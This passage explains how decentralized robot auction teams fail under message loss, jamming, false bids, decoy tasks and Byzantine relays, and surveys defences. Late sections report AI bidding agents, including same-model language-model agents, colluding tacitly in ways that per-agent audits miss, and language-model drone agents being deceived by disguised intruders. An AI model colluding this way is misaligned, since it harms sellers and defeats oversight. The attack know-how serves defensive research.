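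ACBBA robots send only the records that have changed, so they may never resend one that is lost. This probably explains much of the failure. If the robots kept resending their records, five hundred rounds would be plenty, because even at 50% loss the chance that twenty copies in a row all fail is about one in a million.

DMCHBA and HIPC got their perfect scores in a test where all robots start with the same information about targets and positions. DMCHBA robots send no bids, so they would have scored 100 even without communication. HIPC robots do send claims, but their identical starting information makes their teammates easy to predict. Both results show that robots with the same information can coordinate with few or no messages, but not how well they coordinate when their information differs.

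### Replanning on the move

Full missions are a harder test for DMCHBA because the robots move and their position reports also pass through the lossy channel. A robot crosses a target off its list when it reaches the target or receives a report that places a teammate there. The averages below are in grid steps and cover the 24 lossy conditions. DGA, HIPC and PI used different settings for the two columns.

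| | Longest single route | Total travel |
|---|---|---|
| DGA | 24.5 | 67.2 |
| DMCHBA | 24.8 | 90.0 |
| HIPC | 25.1 | 67.0 |
| CBAA | 26.0 | 96.4 |
| ACBBA | 26.9 | 95.7 |
| PI | 29.1 | 105.9 |

Much of the extra travel was to targets that a teammate had already visited. With the settings for total travel, DGA robots made 1.15 such visits per mission, HIPC robots 1.28, DMCHBA robots 1.71 and PI robots 3.41. Message loss moved PI from third best of the six methods in total travel, at 62.5 steps, to worst.

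DGA came last in the static test but did very well in the missions. Once a team is moving, it doesn't need a complete shared plan, because each robot can head for a sensible next target and correct the rest of its route later. At 40% independent loss, DGA's longest route was 24.4 steps, compared with 21.9 with a perfect channel. CBAA sent about two and a half times as many messages per step as DMCHBA but had longer routes on both measures.

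Two features of the missions make message loss look less harmful than it would be in a real building. A mission ended only when the team had visited every target, so neglecting a target added travel but never left a room unsearched. In a real search, a victim could die before the team reached that room. Lott and Honary also exempted collision warnings from loss, so whenever a robot announced the cell it was about to enter, the message got through. The allocators could not use these warnings, so the comparison between allocators is fair, but a radio that loses bids will lose warnings too.

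### When the answer comes too late

Messages in the benchmark took about 0.04 seconds, while a robot took about 1.6 seconds to cross a cell, so message delay was barely a factor. A companion study, *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), tested the delay caused by a robot's computing time instead. Four robots had to visit 50 targets, most of which appeared during the mission, and every message arrived.

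Lott and Honary ran 3,000 missions in which computing took no time, and the robots finished all of them. They then ran the same missions with real computing times, and each robot stood still and set aside incoming messages while it computed. This time 60 missions failed to finish, even though the channel lost no messages. ACBBA was the allocator in 59 of these, about 8% of the missions that used it, and in each the team had stopped making progress.

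The study's main subject was whether robots should wait to take in new tasks in batches. When tasks were rare, waiting for a batch of four added 20 to 24 seconds to the average time before a robot reached a new target. But on a small, slow processor, batching cut HIPC's computing by 60% and its average service time by 39% in four matched scenarios. On a faster computer, the same scenarios took 28% longer with batching. A robot with a slow processor can evidently fall behind because it replans too often.

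### How the guarantee weakens

Averages from simulations don't bound the worst case. Under the greedy rule, agents choose one after another, and each takes the option that adds most to the team's total, given the earlier choices it has heard about. If every agent takes all earlier choices into account, the rule guarantees at least half the best possible total. In *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, Gharesifard and Smith (2017) worked out how much of this guarantee remains when agents learn of only some earlier choices. As in the proofs for CBBA, gains must diminish, but here the condition applies to the team's total.

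If no agent hears any other, the guarantee for n agents falls from 1/2 to 1/n. When a fully informed team of any size loses a single link, the guarantee that Gharesifard and Smith could prove falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The drop is so steep because the agent that loses information may be the one whose choice matters most.

Grimsman, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization*, found tighter limits:

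1/(α + 1) ≤ guaranteed share of the best total ≤ 1/α

Here α is roughly the size of the largest set of agents in which none hears another's choice. The exact definition allows fractions, which raises α slightly for some networks. In a fully informed team, α is 1. With the link between R1 and R2 cut, α is 2, because neither hears the other's choice.

The guarantee for that broken network is exactly a third, and a small example shows that a team can do that badly. Suppose every room is worth 1 to any robot that can reach it. R1 can reach A or B, R2 can reach A or C, and R3 can reach only A. R1 and R2 each have two equally good options, and both happen to pick A. R3 also goes to A, so the team searches one room when it could have searched all three. If R2 had heard R1's choice, it would have gone to C and the team would have searched two.

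The formula also shows which links are worth protecting. When links are scarce, the best design divides the team into equal groups, with full sharing inside each group and none between them. For ten agents, 20 links are enough for two groups of five and a guarantee of one third. Losing any one of those links lowers the best possible guarantee to one quarter, which is achievable with only 12 links. Going from 12 links to 19 therefore doesn't improve the worst case, though it may well improve average performance. In the running example, the broken team still gets 16 of 23, or 70%.

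### Jamming

Messages fail at random in all three of Lott and Honary's loss models, whereas a jammer can choose which ones to block. Each round of the running example has four deliveries: R1 to R2, R2 to R1, R2 to R3 and R3 to R2. Only R1's message to R2 affects the outcome, because it is the only one that makes a robot change rooms.

If each delivery fails independently a quarter of the time and R1 repeats its list every round, R2 has a 75% chance of learning about R1's bid in the first round and a 94% chance of learning about it by the second. If an attacker instead transmits noise near R2 whenever R1 is sending, the channel still loses a quarter of its messages, but the team ends up with 16 every time. A loss rate is therefore a poor guide to how a team will cope with jamming, which nothing in the benchmark tests. The bursty model comes closest, since it silences one link for a long stretch,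 but it picks the link at random.

Robots can limit the damage by making their behaviour partly random. Varghese and Lynch devised such a method for the generals' problem, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyses it in terms of knowledge. One robot secretly draws a number between 1 and R, where R is the number of rounds, and attaches it to its messages. As messages get through, each robot counts how many levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" it has reached. It goes ahead with the swap only if its count is at least as high as the number drawn. Two robots' counts never differ by more than one, so the robots act differently only if their counts differ and the number drawn equals the higher one. The chance of that is at most 1 in R.

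Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can reduce the chance of half a swap below 1 in R in R rounds if it must also go ahead whenever all are willing and every message arrives. After ten rounds, an attacker can still cause half a swap one time in ten. Random loss is far easier to overcome. If R2 is certain to accept the swap, R1 can send its proposal ten times and move without waiting for a reply. At 50% independent loss, all ten copies fail about once in a thousand tries. The 1-in-R method assumes that the attacker chooses which messages to block in advance and can't read the secret number, so a jammer that can read the traffic could do more damage.

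### Splits and reunions

Jamming, thick walls or distance can divide a team into groups that have no contact for a long time. Suppose the robots have agreed on the allocation worth 23, and then R1 goes silent. R2 and R3 can't tell whether it has crashed or gone out of range. If they leave room A to R1, nobody searches it if R1 has crashed, but if they take it over, the team searches it twice if R1 is still working. Teams that listen for a regular heartbeat signal have to decide how long a silence to treat as a crash. No choice of limit avoids both problems, because a short one leads to duplicated work and a long one to neglected tasks.

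The guarantee falls as the number of groups rises. For k groups that share everything internally and nothing with each other, Gharesifard and Smith proved that the team gets at least 1/(2k) of the best total. The formula from Grimsman and colleagues improves this bound to 1/(k + 1), which raises the guarantee for four groups from an eighth of the best total to a fifth.

Once contact returns, the bundle auction can reach agreement again, because its convergence theory allows links to come and go. In this section's opening example, R2 receives the bid of 10 as soon as its link to R1 is restored. If R2 hasn't yet acted on A, it switches to B and the team's total returns to 23. A split does harm mainly because the robots keep working during it.

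Stale bids can outlast the split. For example, R1's bid of 10 for A can remain after R1 has crashed while out of contact. CBBA's time stamps can't identify such bids, because the last message from a crashed robot can be just as old as the last message from one that is out of range. A split also cuts off reports of finished tasks, so teams that expect to split would do better to exchange full lists of finished tasks when they meet. These lists are easy to merge in any order because a finished task stays finished, whereas a robot may withdraw its bid.

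### Which remedies help

Repeating a message works well against independent loss. At a loss rate of 50%, all five copies of a message are lost only 3% of the time. In the bursty model, all five are lost 33% of the time, because a link that has just failed will probably fail again. Repetition does not help against a jammer that transmits whenever R1 does.

Sending messages only when something changes reduces traffic, but it also removes the repeats that could make up for a lost message. Under a strict version of this rule, R1 announces its bid of 10 for room A only once. If the message to R2 is lost, R2 keeps heading for A. ACBBA relaxes the rule by having R1 reply to any lower bid for its room, but R1 can reply only to bids it receives.

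The event-triggered method of Aznar and colleagues adds a timer that forces an exchange after a long silence, so lost information can eventually be sent again. The fairest comparison is with a version that runs the same robot software but communicates on a fixed schedule. In 50 simulated rescue missions with a perfect channel, the event-triggered robots sent 27,853 messages and rescued 31,800 victims, while the scheduled ones sent 81,153 and rescued 32,807. With 30% of packets lost and limited bandwidth, the event-triggered robots rescued 32,287 victims and the scheduled ones 31,932, so loss did no visible harm to the event-triggered team.

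The setting was forgiving, however. The robots had a radio range of 57 metres in an arena 64 metres across, so almost any two could communicate directly. A new victim also replaced each one rescued, so a robot beaten to one victim soon had another to go to. Plain CBBA rescued about a third fewer people in the perfect-channel missions, but that gap doesn't measure the value of better communication, because Aznar and colleagues ran plain CBBA without the software that lets a robot recover from a failed action by itself.

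Predicting what teammates will do reduces the need for messages at the moment of decision. HIPC had the lowest total travel across Lott and Honary's conditions with message loss, and its longest route grew more slowly with loss than those of most other methods. But HIPC robots catch wrong predictions by checking them against their teammates' claims, so under heavy jamming they cannot tell when a prediction is wrong.

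Shorter bundles limit how many task assignments a robot can have wrong. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* tested six bundle limits, from 1 task to 12, on 300 layouts with ten targets, once with a perfect channel and once with 25% independent message loss. With a perfect channel, a limit of 12 gave the least total travel for ACBBA, PI and HIPC. With loss, the best limit for ACBBA and PI fell to 2. ACBBA teams with a limit of 12 travelled 66 steps in total on the perfect channel and about 108 on the lossy one. A limit of 2 reduced the lossy total to about 94. With loss, the longest single route was also 30% longer for ACBBA and 42% longer for PI with a limit of 12 than with a limit of 2.

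Lott and Honary suggest that long bundles leave more outdated claims in the records when messages fail, though they did not count such claims directly. Results from HIPC partly support this. Robots using HIPC work out part of the division of labour for themselves, and they still did best with bundle limits of 8 or 12 when messages were lost.

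## False bids and false tasks

A team can fail even when every message arrives on time, because an auction doesn't ensure that bids are true. Suppose R3 bids 11 for room A when its true score is 4. R1, whose score for A is 10, gives up the room and bids 6 for B. R2 has also lost A and bids 7 for B, so R1 ends up in C, where its score is 2. The robots' lists match and no two claims conflict, but the team's total is 4 + 7 + 2 = 13 instead of 23.

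Bidding too low also harms the team. Suppose searching A wears down a robot's tracks, so R1's owner has it report 5 for A instead of 10. R1 then bids for B, R2 takes A, and R3 takes C. This shifts the wear from R1 to R2, and the team's total drops by 3 points to 20.

R3 does the most damage with the simplest lie, which is to bid 100 for every room and then search none. R1 and R2 cannot beat the recorded bid for any room, so they stay idle and the total is 0. R3 can't reach R1 by radio, but R2's software forwards the false bids as it would any others. In the version of CBAA that Lott and Honary tested, a robot may forward another robot's winning bid, and a message releasing a task cannot erase a stronger competing claim. R1 and R2 therefore cannot clear the 100s from the records, and the total stays at 0 even if R3 leaves the building.

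### Why old bids block the bundle algorithm

CBBA's time stamps don't help here, because no newer information about R3 arrives once it has left. R1 and R2 both list R3 as the winner of every room, so the rules don't change those entries. A team could add a heartbeat signal and clear the claims of any robot that goes silent, but R3 could then keep its claims without doing any work, as long as it stayed in radio contact.

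Wang, Hudack and Mou (2021), in *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, traced the permanent blockage to one rule: a CBBA robot bids only where its score beats the recorded price. Their Iterated Auction-Consensus Algorithm (IACA) drops that rule. At the start of each round, every robot discards the old prices and writes down its own bid for every task, as if it were going to win them all. A bid is the task's initial value, reduced according to how long the robot would take to finish it:

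rᵢⱼ = cⱼ λⱼ^δ

where cⱼ is the initial value, λⱼ is a number between 0 and 1, and δ is the time until robot i finishes task j. A robot with a full bundle bids zero on any task outside it.

The robots then run max-consensus until the highest bid for each task has had time to cross the whole network. Each robot checks its bundle from the front and keeps only the tasks before the first one that another robot has won. If it has lost nothing and has space left, it adds the best of the tasks it has just won. Bundles therefore grow by at most one task per round, and robots don't need time stamps.

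In the running example, R1 and R2 would recover in one round after R3 left. R1 bids 10, 6 and 2 for rooms A, B and C, and R2 bids 8, 7 and 3. R1 wins A and R2 wins B with the highest bids, for a total of 17. Room C stays unsearched only because each robot can search just one room.

Wang and colleagues simulated the attack on a team of four robots, each with space for 20 tasks. A malicious robot joined in the third round, placed very large bids on everything and left in the eighth. The CBBA team's total reward fell to zero and stayed there. The IACA team's total stopped rising while the attacker was present, then rose again as soon as it left. In 100 random layouts without an attacker, IACA's total reward was between 99.8% and 100.15% of CBBA's. IACA needed less computing, though CBBA sent slightly fewer messages when bundles were long and tasks were plentiful.

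IACA performed better during the attack than the published rules suggest. A robot keeps a task only while it is the highest bidder, so huge bids on every task should have emptied the robots' existing bundles as well as blocking new tasks. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the total held steady.

Either way, the attacker can keep the team from making any progress for as long as it stays by sending one set of false bids per round. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who keeps broadcasting will expose itself, but they provide no way to detect and remove it. IACA also relies on synchronized rounds, which Johnson and colleagues found hard to maintain on real robots. IACA does not counter R3's bid of 11 for room A, because R3 can repeat that bid in every round.

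### Resets, signatures and bid histories

A simpler remedy keeps CBBA and adds a timer. Space Simulator, a program that simulates robot teams, documents one on its *CBBA* page. If a robot can see tasks nearby but its bundle has been empty for longer than a set limit (500 seconds by default), it deletes all its recorded winning bids and winners. In the corridor example, a room loses a point for every minute of delay, so each room would lose more than 8 points during that wait, including all 7 of R2's points for B. With a shorter limit, honest robots would delete valid claims whenever the team had more robots than tasks.

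The timer also starts only when a bundle is empty, so an attacker can avoid triggering it by leaving each robot one trivial task. And if R2 resets its list before R1 does, R1 may send the old 100s back.

A digital signature lets a receiver check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* proposes that agents sign their messages and keep a history of their direct neighbours' bids. An agent could then recognise when a neighbour keeps bidding on an item it has already lost, and ignore those invalid bids. This attack can otherwise stop the auction from ever settling. Mirzaei and Esposito, who wrote the paper, leave the design of a full detection method open.

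Such a detector would have to allow some repeat bids, because honest CBBA robots sometimes have good reason to bid again on a task they have lost. In the corridor, R2 raised its losing bid of 3 for B to 7 once it no longer had to go to A first. If the detector rejected every bid after a defeat, R1 would keep both A and B, R2 would stand idle, and the total would be 21 instead of 23.

One modified version of CBBA limits how far agents follow the group's bids. Each agent agrees to only part of the mission plan, so an attacker that exaggerates its scores or keeps changing them has less influence over the whole plan.

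A cap on bids would stop the crudest attack. No room in the corridor is worth more than 12 points, so the robots could reject a bid of 100. But R3 could still bid 11 for A, which is a reasonable bid from a robot one minute away. If the team knows that R3 is eight minutes away, it can work out the true score and reject the bid. Usually, though, a score also depends on things only the bidder can measure, such as its remaining battery power or the condition of its sensors, so R3 can claim that its camera is unusually good. This bid passes all of these defences because it is fresh, below the cap and signed with R3's own key, and R3 never bids on A again after losing it.

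### Checking the work afterwards

Teammates can detect false bids by comparing them with results. If R3 promises 11 points in room A and delivers 4, its teammates can scale down its next bid by the same ratio, so that another 11 counts as 4 and R1 wins the room. R3 could get around this by bidding 28, which would count as just over 10, unless the team also caps bids at 12.

Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, built this kind of check into a simulated taxi service that used real demand data from San Francisco. Compromised vehicles reported false positions to attract passengers, then never picked them up. The check combined evidence about the reported positions with later records of completed pickups, how often assignments changed, and expired requests. It classed each vehicle as cooperative,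 suspect or adversarial, and removed the adversarial ones from future planning.

The behavioural record mattered because attackers who misreported their positions only slightly were hard to detect from location data alone. Until the monitor caught them, they could also make the service's planner perform worse than the simpler rule it was meant to improve. The planner simulated future pickups before choosing assignments, on the assumption that compromised vehicles would do their share. Removing the attackers restored the planner's advantage.

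This system has a central server that sees every assignment and outcome, and it assumes that a vehicle cannot change its identity. Without such a server, R1 and R2 would have to collect the evidence themselves. They could learn little from a single failure, since rubble might have blocked an honest robot, and by the time they had seen several, the harm would already have happened. Checking results also misses underbids. If R1 says it would do badly in A and goes to B instead, there is no result from A to compare with its bid.

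Deposits penalize robots for false reports that others disprove. *A Blockchain Framework for Equitable and Secure Task Allocation in Robot Swarms* (Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated robots that map landmarks and record their reports on a blockchain, a shared ledger of which every robot keeps a copy. Each report requires a deposit of digital tokens. Other robots visit the reported location and file their own reports. Once the combined deposits are large enough, a program on the ledger decides whether to accept the original report by a vote weighted by deposits. Robots on the winning side get their deposits back and share those of the losers.

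In a team of 15 robots, one that always lied soon ran out of tokens, and the errors in the finished map were about the same as without it. The rewards also helped divide the work. Robots with accurate sensors chose to locate landmarks about 90% of the time, while those with poor sensors mostly explored open space. This division reduced the average landmark error by a third compared with an earlier scheme that paid both kinds of work alike. Robohub's *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023) describes related experiments by Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo on real as well as simulated robots.

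Deposits work here because a second robot can go and look at a landmark, but it has no such way to check R3's claim that searching A would use little of R3's battery power. The scheme also assumes that malicious robots hold no more than a third of the tokens.

### Payments that make honesty pay

If nobody can check a private score, the remaining option is to ensure that its owner gains nothing by lying about it. This suits robots with different owners, who care about their own earnings but do not want to sabotage the team. In *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation*, Lujak, Giordani and colleagues (2020) give the examples of ride hailing and meal delivery, where independent drivers use their own vehicles. They warn that a participant can misstate shared values to steer the others' decisions.

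The standard solution is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which takes its name from three economists. It collects every robot's reported scores and chooses the allocation with the highest total. Each robot then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment by i = (best total the others could have without i) − (total the others get in the chosen allocation)

For a single room, this amounts to charging the winner the second-highest bid. With honest reports in the running example, the payments are:

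| | Room | Score | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| R2 | B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| R3 | C | 6 | 0 | 6 |

R1 pays 1 because without it R2 could have taken A for 8 instead of B for 7. R2 and R3 pay nothing because neither keeps the others from a better room.

Suppose R3 wants room A. A bid of 11 no longer wins it, because the mechanism compares whole allocations. With R3 in A, the other two robots can get at most 9 between them, so R3 must report more than 14 to beat the total of 23 from honest bids. If it reports 15, it gets the room. The others would have had 17 without R3 and now have 9, so R3 pays 8 for a room worth 4 to it. It loses 4, whereas it would have gained 6 by bidding honestly.

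The same reasoning applies to every possible lie. A robot's gain is its own true score plus the others' reported total, minus the total the others could have had without it. The robot cannot change the amount subtracted. The rest is the team total that the mechanism would calculate if the robot reported truthfully, and an honest report makes the mechanism choose the allocation that maximizes this total. The robot therefore cannot gain more by lying, whatever the others report.

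### Where the payments fail

This argument holds only if R3 minds losing 4 points. Reporting 15 for A makes the team lose 10 points, and a saboteur would gladly accept that exchange. R3 could instead report 100 for every room. The mechanism would then give it C, where it least obstructs the others, and charge it nothing, and R3 could leave C unsearched. The mechanism's one-room limit confines the damage to C, and the team still gets 17.

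Two robots can also collude to reduce a payment. R1's payment of 1 depends on R2's score of 8 for A. If R2 reports 7 instead, the allocation stays the same, but R1 pays nothing and can share the saving with R2. VCG protects only against robots that lie alone. Newer designs often have the same limit. *TRUST-SC* (2026) describes an auction for jobs at particular locations. The auction groups the workers, filters them by quality, and then matches the highest offers with the lowest asking prices. Its proof of truthfulness shows only that no participant gains by deviating while the others stay honest.

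The best allocation of bundles of linked tasks is often too hard to compute. A team might use a faster approximate method and keep the VCG payments, but *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) points out that agents may then gain by misreporting their scores. The earlier example of the greedy rule shows why. Robot P scores 10 and 9 on two tasks, and robot Q scores 9 and 0. The rule gives P the first task and leaves Q with the second, where it scores 0. Without P, Q would have scored 9, so P pays 9 and gains 1. If P reports 8 for the first task instead of 10, the rule gives P the second task and Q the first. P then pays nothing and gains 9.

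The lie raises the team's total from 10 to 18 because it corrects a mistake by the greedy rule. But P had to know Q's scores to do this, and robots that guess at each other's scores can just as easily make the allocation worse. CBBA reaches the same allocation as the greedy rule, so adding VCG payments to it would not make honest bidding the best policy. Robots also have a reason to misreport when tasks arrive over time. Mirzaei and Esposito note that a bidder in a consensus auction doesn't know whether more items will come, and may hold back capacity for stronger bids later.

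VCG also needs someone to collect the reports and work out the payments. In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025), a central authority does this, and *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014), which deals with agents that may fail at tasks they have won, also relies on a centre. A decentralized team has no such authority, and giving the job to one robot gives that robot a new way to cheat. R1 should pay the second-highest bid for room A, which is 8. If R2 runs the auction and keeps the proceeds, it can invent a bidder who offers 9, and R1 then pays 9.

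*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) reduces this risk with commitments. All bidders broadcast their bids in a locked form they can't change, and unlock them only when everyone has committed. R2 must therefore choose its invented bidder's bid before it sees the real ones. R2 could still decide afterwards whether to unlock the invented bid, but the paper proves that, under certain conditions, an auctioneer does best by unlocking it.

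*SPARCAS* (2019) shows that small groups can do without an auctioneer. Robots that meet at an intersection exchange reports, and each computes the same allocation and VCG payments for that intersection. Robots elsewhere are unaffected, so the team can gain or lose members freely. But every robot at the intersection has to receive the same reports and calculate honestly.

*A Distributed Auctioneer for Resource Allocation in Decentralized Systems* (Khan, Vilaça and colleagues, 2018) describes an auction in which the participants who calculate the result might cheat. Several computers that offer resources, such as internet bandwidth, jointly act as the auctioneer. They first agree on a common list of bids, so that a bidder gains nothing by sending different bids to different computers, and then compute the allocation and payments. If their results differ, they cancel the auction and nobody gets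 paid. Khan and colleagues proved that no group of up to k computers can profit by departing from the protocol, as long as enough others are outside the group.

The threat of cancellation keeps selfish participants honest because they want to be paid. A saboteur may prefer cancellation and can cause it by reporting a different result every time. The design also assumes that every message eventually arrives and that some outside system enforces the payments. Khan and colleagues note that when buyers and sellers both submit bids, no method can guarantee all three of honest bidding, the best overall outcome, and payments from buyers that cover what the sellers receive.

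### Bidders that learn to collude

Bidders can collude without an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz had two programs bid against each other repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, the average bid fell to 0.24, although nobody had instructed the programs to cooperate. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid, the programs learned to bid competitively.

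Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the difference to what happens when one program experiments with a higher bid. If both programs bid low in a second-price auction, any higher bid wins the item at the same low price, so competition soon returns. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so only bids slightly above the current level are profitable. The programs therefore return to low bids more easily. When the auction reported to the loser the minimum bid that would have won, even first-price bidding became highly competitive.

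Language models can behave in a similar way. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) mainly studied models that set prices for competing sellers, but also covered the same kind of first-price auction with two bidders. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) cites such spontaneous collusion among commercial language models and shows that it also arises with a standard family of learning methods designed to minimize regret. The paper also identifies learners that cannot collude, namely those that avoid any action that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

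Agents that share a model may be able to collude without learning from each other. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026), two firms use bidding agents built on the same model. The agents exchange no messages, and each agent's bids look competitive on their own, yet the seller receives less than it would from two independent bidders. Suppose, for example, that each agent bids 10 half the time and 6 half the time, and the seller receives the higher bid. If the agents choose independently, at least one bids 10 in three auctions out of four, and the seller averages 9. If they always make the same choice, the seller averages 8. An audit of either agent's bids alone would find no difference between the two cases. Robots in one fleet often run identical software, so checking them one at a time could miss the same kind of correlation.

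It is unclear how much of this applies to robot teams. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cautions that the contrast between first-price and second-price auctions came entirely from Q-learning experiments, while the main bidding systems on advertising platforms work differently and focus on spreading a fixed budget. Most studies of algorithmic collusion also involve only two competitors, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that both theory and laboratory experiments find collusion harder to sustain in larger groups. Robots in a consensus auction also routinely see the winning bids, and seeing them restored competition in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment. In a team without payments, learned bidders have no price to push down. The risk is greatest where owners earn money from tasks, because bids that follow a learned pricing pattern no longer show which robot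 is best suited to the work.

### Sincere bids on invented work

An attacker who cannot join the team can still give it false tasks. Suppose someone places a heated dummy in a fourth room, D, close to R1. R1's heat camera detects what appears to be a victim, so R1 scores the room 12. R2 and R3 are far away and score it lower than the rooms they would otherwise bid for. R1 bids 12 for D, R2 takes A for 8, and R3 takes C for 6. The recorded total is 26, higher than the 23 the team would have scored without the dummy, but the real total is 14 because D contains no victim. No robot searches B.

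Every bid in this auction is honest. The signatures are valid, the bid histories contain nothing suspicious, and VCG payments would only give R1 an incentive to report its mistaken score truthfully. A better allocator would not help either, because 26 is already the best total for the tasks as the robots see them.

An attacker can also disguise a real task so that agents ignore it. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) tested teams of drones that use language models to decide which of them should intercept which intruder. In some runs, the researchers showed the models each intruder as a picture of a drone built from a stuffed bird. In one published example, a low-cost model mistook two of these for birds and named another contact as the only confirmed threat. A stronger model recognised artificial birds and sent interceptors after them. In another example, the low-cost model sent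 an interceptor after a contact that the stronger model identified as a civilian quadcopter, which would be a false task if the stronger model was right.

Attackers can submit fake tasks to services that accept tasks from the public. In mobile crowdsensing, for example, a platform asks phone owners to collect measurements at certain places. Fake requests drain the phones' batteries and keep the platform's servers busy. Trained classifiers can filter out these requests, but an attacker can train a program to generate fakes that closely resemble genuine ones.

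Requiring a second sighting before a task goes on the list would catch many decoys but would add an extra trip for every real task. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues faced this trade-off in their mapping experiments. Their robots used unconfirmed reports of open space to decide where to search next, which cut the average time to discover all the landmarks by 31% compared with wandering at random. But malicious robots could file false reports that sent the others to the wrong places, and the search took longer as the number of malicious robots grew. The finished map stayed accurate because the robots did verify landmarks before adding them. Verifying every report of open space as well could reduce the delays from attacks, but the researchers expect that it would make the whole search far slower.

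A team could instead lower its scores for tasks that might be fake. If half of all sightings like the one in room D are dummies, R1 should score the room 6 rather than 12. It then prefers A, and the team gets its 23 points. But the discount also applies to a real victim in D, whom the robots would leave until last. By planting enough dummies, an attacker can make the team neglect real victims without sending it any false messages.

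## False identities, false positions and tampered messages

The defences against false bids work only if each message comes from the robot named as its sender and arrives unaltered. Suppose an attacker controls R2, which relays everything between R1 and R3. R2 tells R1 that R3 has bid 12 for room A, and tells R3 that R1 has bid 12 for room C. R1 gives up A, R3 gives up C, and both drive to B, the best room left to either of them. R2 stays where it is. The team searches one room worth 6 instead of three worth 23 in total, and neither honest robot has any record that contradicts what R2 told it.

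R2 is a Byzantine agent because it tells different lies to different neighbours. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) reserves the word "malicious" for a weaker attacker, which has to send the same lie to all its neighbours, as in a radio broadcast. A team can survive more malicious agents than Byzantine ones.

### How many liars a team can survive

Three robots can't guarantee agreement if one of them is Byzantine, however good their links are. Suppose all three are in direct contact and R3 announces which room it will take, telling R1 "A" and R2 "B". R1 asks R2 what R3 said, and R2 truthfully answers "B". R1 now knows that one of the others is lying, but not which. If R2 were the liar and R3 were honest, R1 would have received the same messages and should have believed "A". R1 therefore has to settle on A in both cases. By the same reasoning R2 has to settle on B, so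 the two honest robots disagree.

A fourth robot, R4, breaks the tie. If R3 tells R4 "A", then R1, R2 and R4 can compare what they heard, and each finds two reports of A and one of B. *Resilience for Distributed Consensus With Constraints* (Wang, Mou and Sundaram, 2025) gives the general limit from the early literature. A team of m agents can reach agreement with at most (m − 1)/3 Byzantine members, so a team of ten robots can tolerate three.

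The number of attackers a network can tolerate also depends on its connectivity, meaning the number of separate routes between agents. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) describes a classical result that honest agents can always agree only if the attackers number less than half the connectivity. Tolerating one lying agent therefore requires three separate routes, and the line from R1 through R2 to R3 has one.

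Digital signatures remove the one-third limit, provided that every message arrives by a known deadline. In the three-robot example, R2 can forward R3's signed "B" to R1, which then holds two contradictory announcements signed with the same key. That proves R3 lied, so both honest robots can ignore R3. Signatures would also have stopped the attack at the start of this section, because R2 could not have forged a bid of 12 from R3.

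R2 could still have withheld R1's real bid. It could also have passed on an old bid that R1 had since withdrawn, unless the signature also covered a time stamp. An attacker who steals a robot's key can sign anything in its name. A signature also doesn't prove that the content is true. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) points out that an agent can falsify its own starting value, follow the protocol from then on, and never be detected.

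### Filtering out extreme values

Many robot teams need to agree on a number, such as a common speed or the time left before a building becomes unsafe. Usually, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with an average of its own and its neighbours' values. One attacker can defeat this method by sending the same false number every round, which gradually pulls the other robots' values towards it.

The main defence is an algorithm called Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced, or W-MSR. The team first chooses F, the largest number of attackers it wants to withstand. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, set out what each honest robot then does in every round:

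1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values larger than its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

Suppose five robots, all in contact with each other, estimate how many minutes they have left in the building. The honest estimates are 20, 22, 24 and 26, and an attacker sends 100 to everyone. Plain averaging with equal weights would take every honest robot to 38.4 in one round, and higher in the next. With F = 1, the first round goes as follows:

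| Robot's own value | Values it discards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 23 |
| 22 | 20 and 100 | 24 |
| 24 | 20 and 100 | 24 |
| 26 | 20 and 100 | 24 |

If the attacker keeps sending 100, the honest robots settle at 24. Their true average was 23, so the filter doesn't recover the answer they would have reached without an attacker. It guarantees only that they agree on a value within the range of their own starting values. An attacker who sent 25 could still influence the result, but couldn't push it outside that range.

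The guarantee depends on a property of the network called (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness. The property holds if, for every two separate groups of robots, either every robot in one of the groups has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group, or at least F + 1 robots across the two groups do. The threshold is F + 1 because a robot with only F outside neighbours may discard everything they send, and two groups of such robots could then settle permanently on different values.

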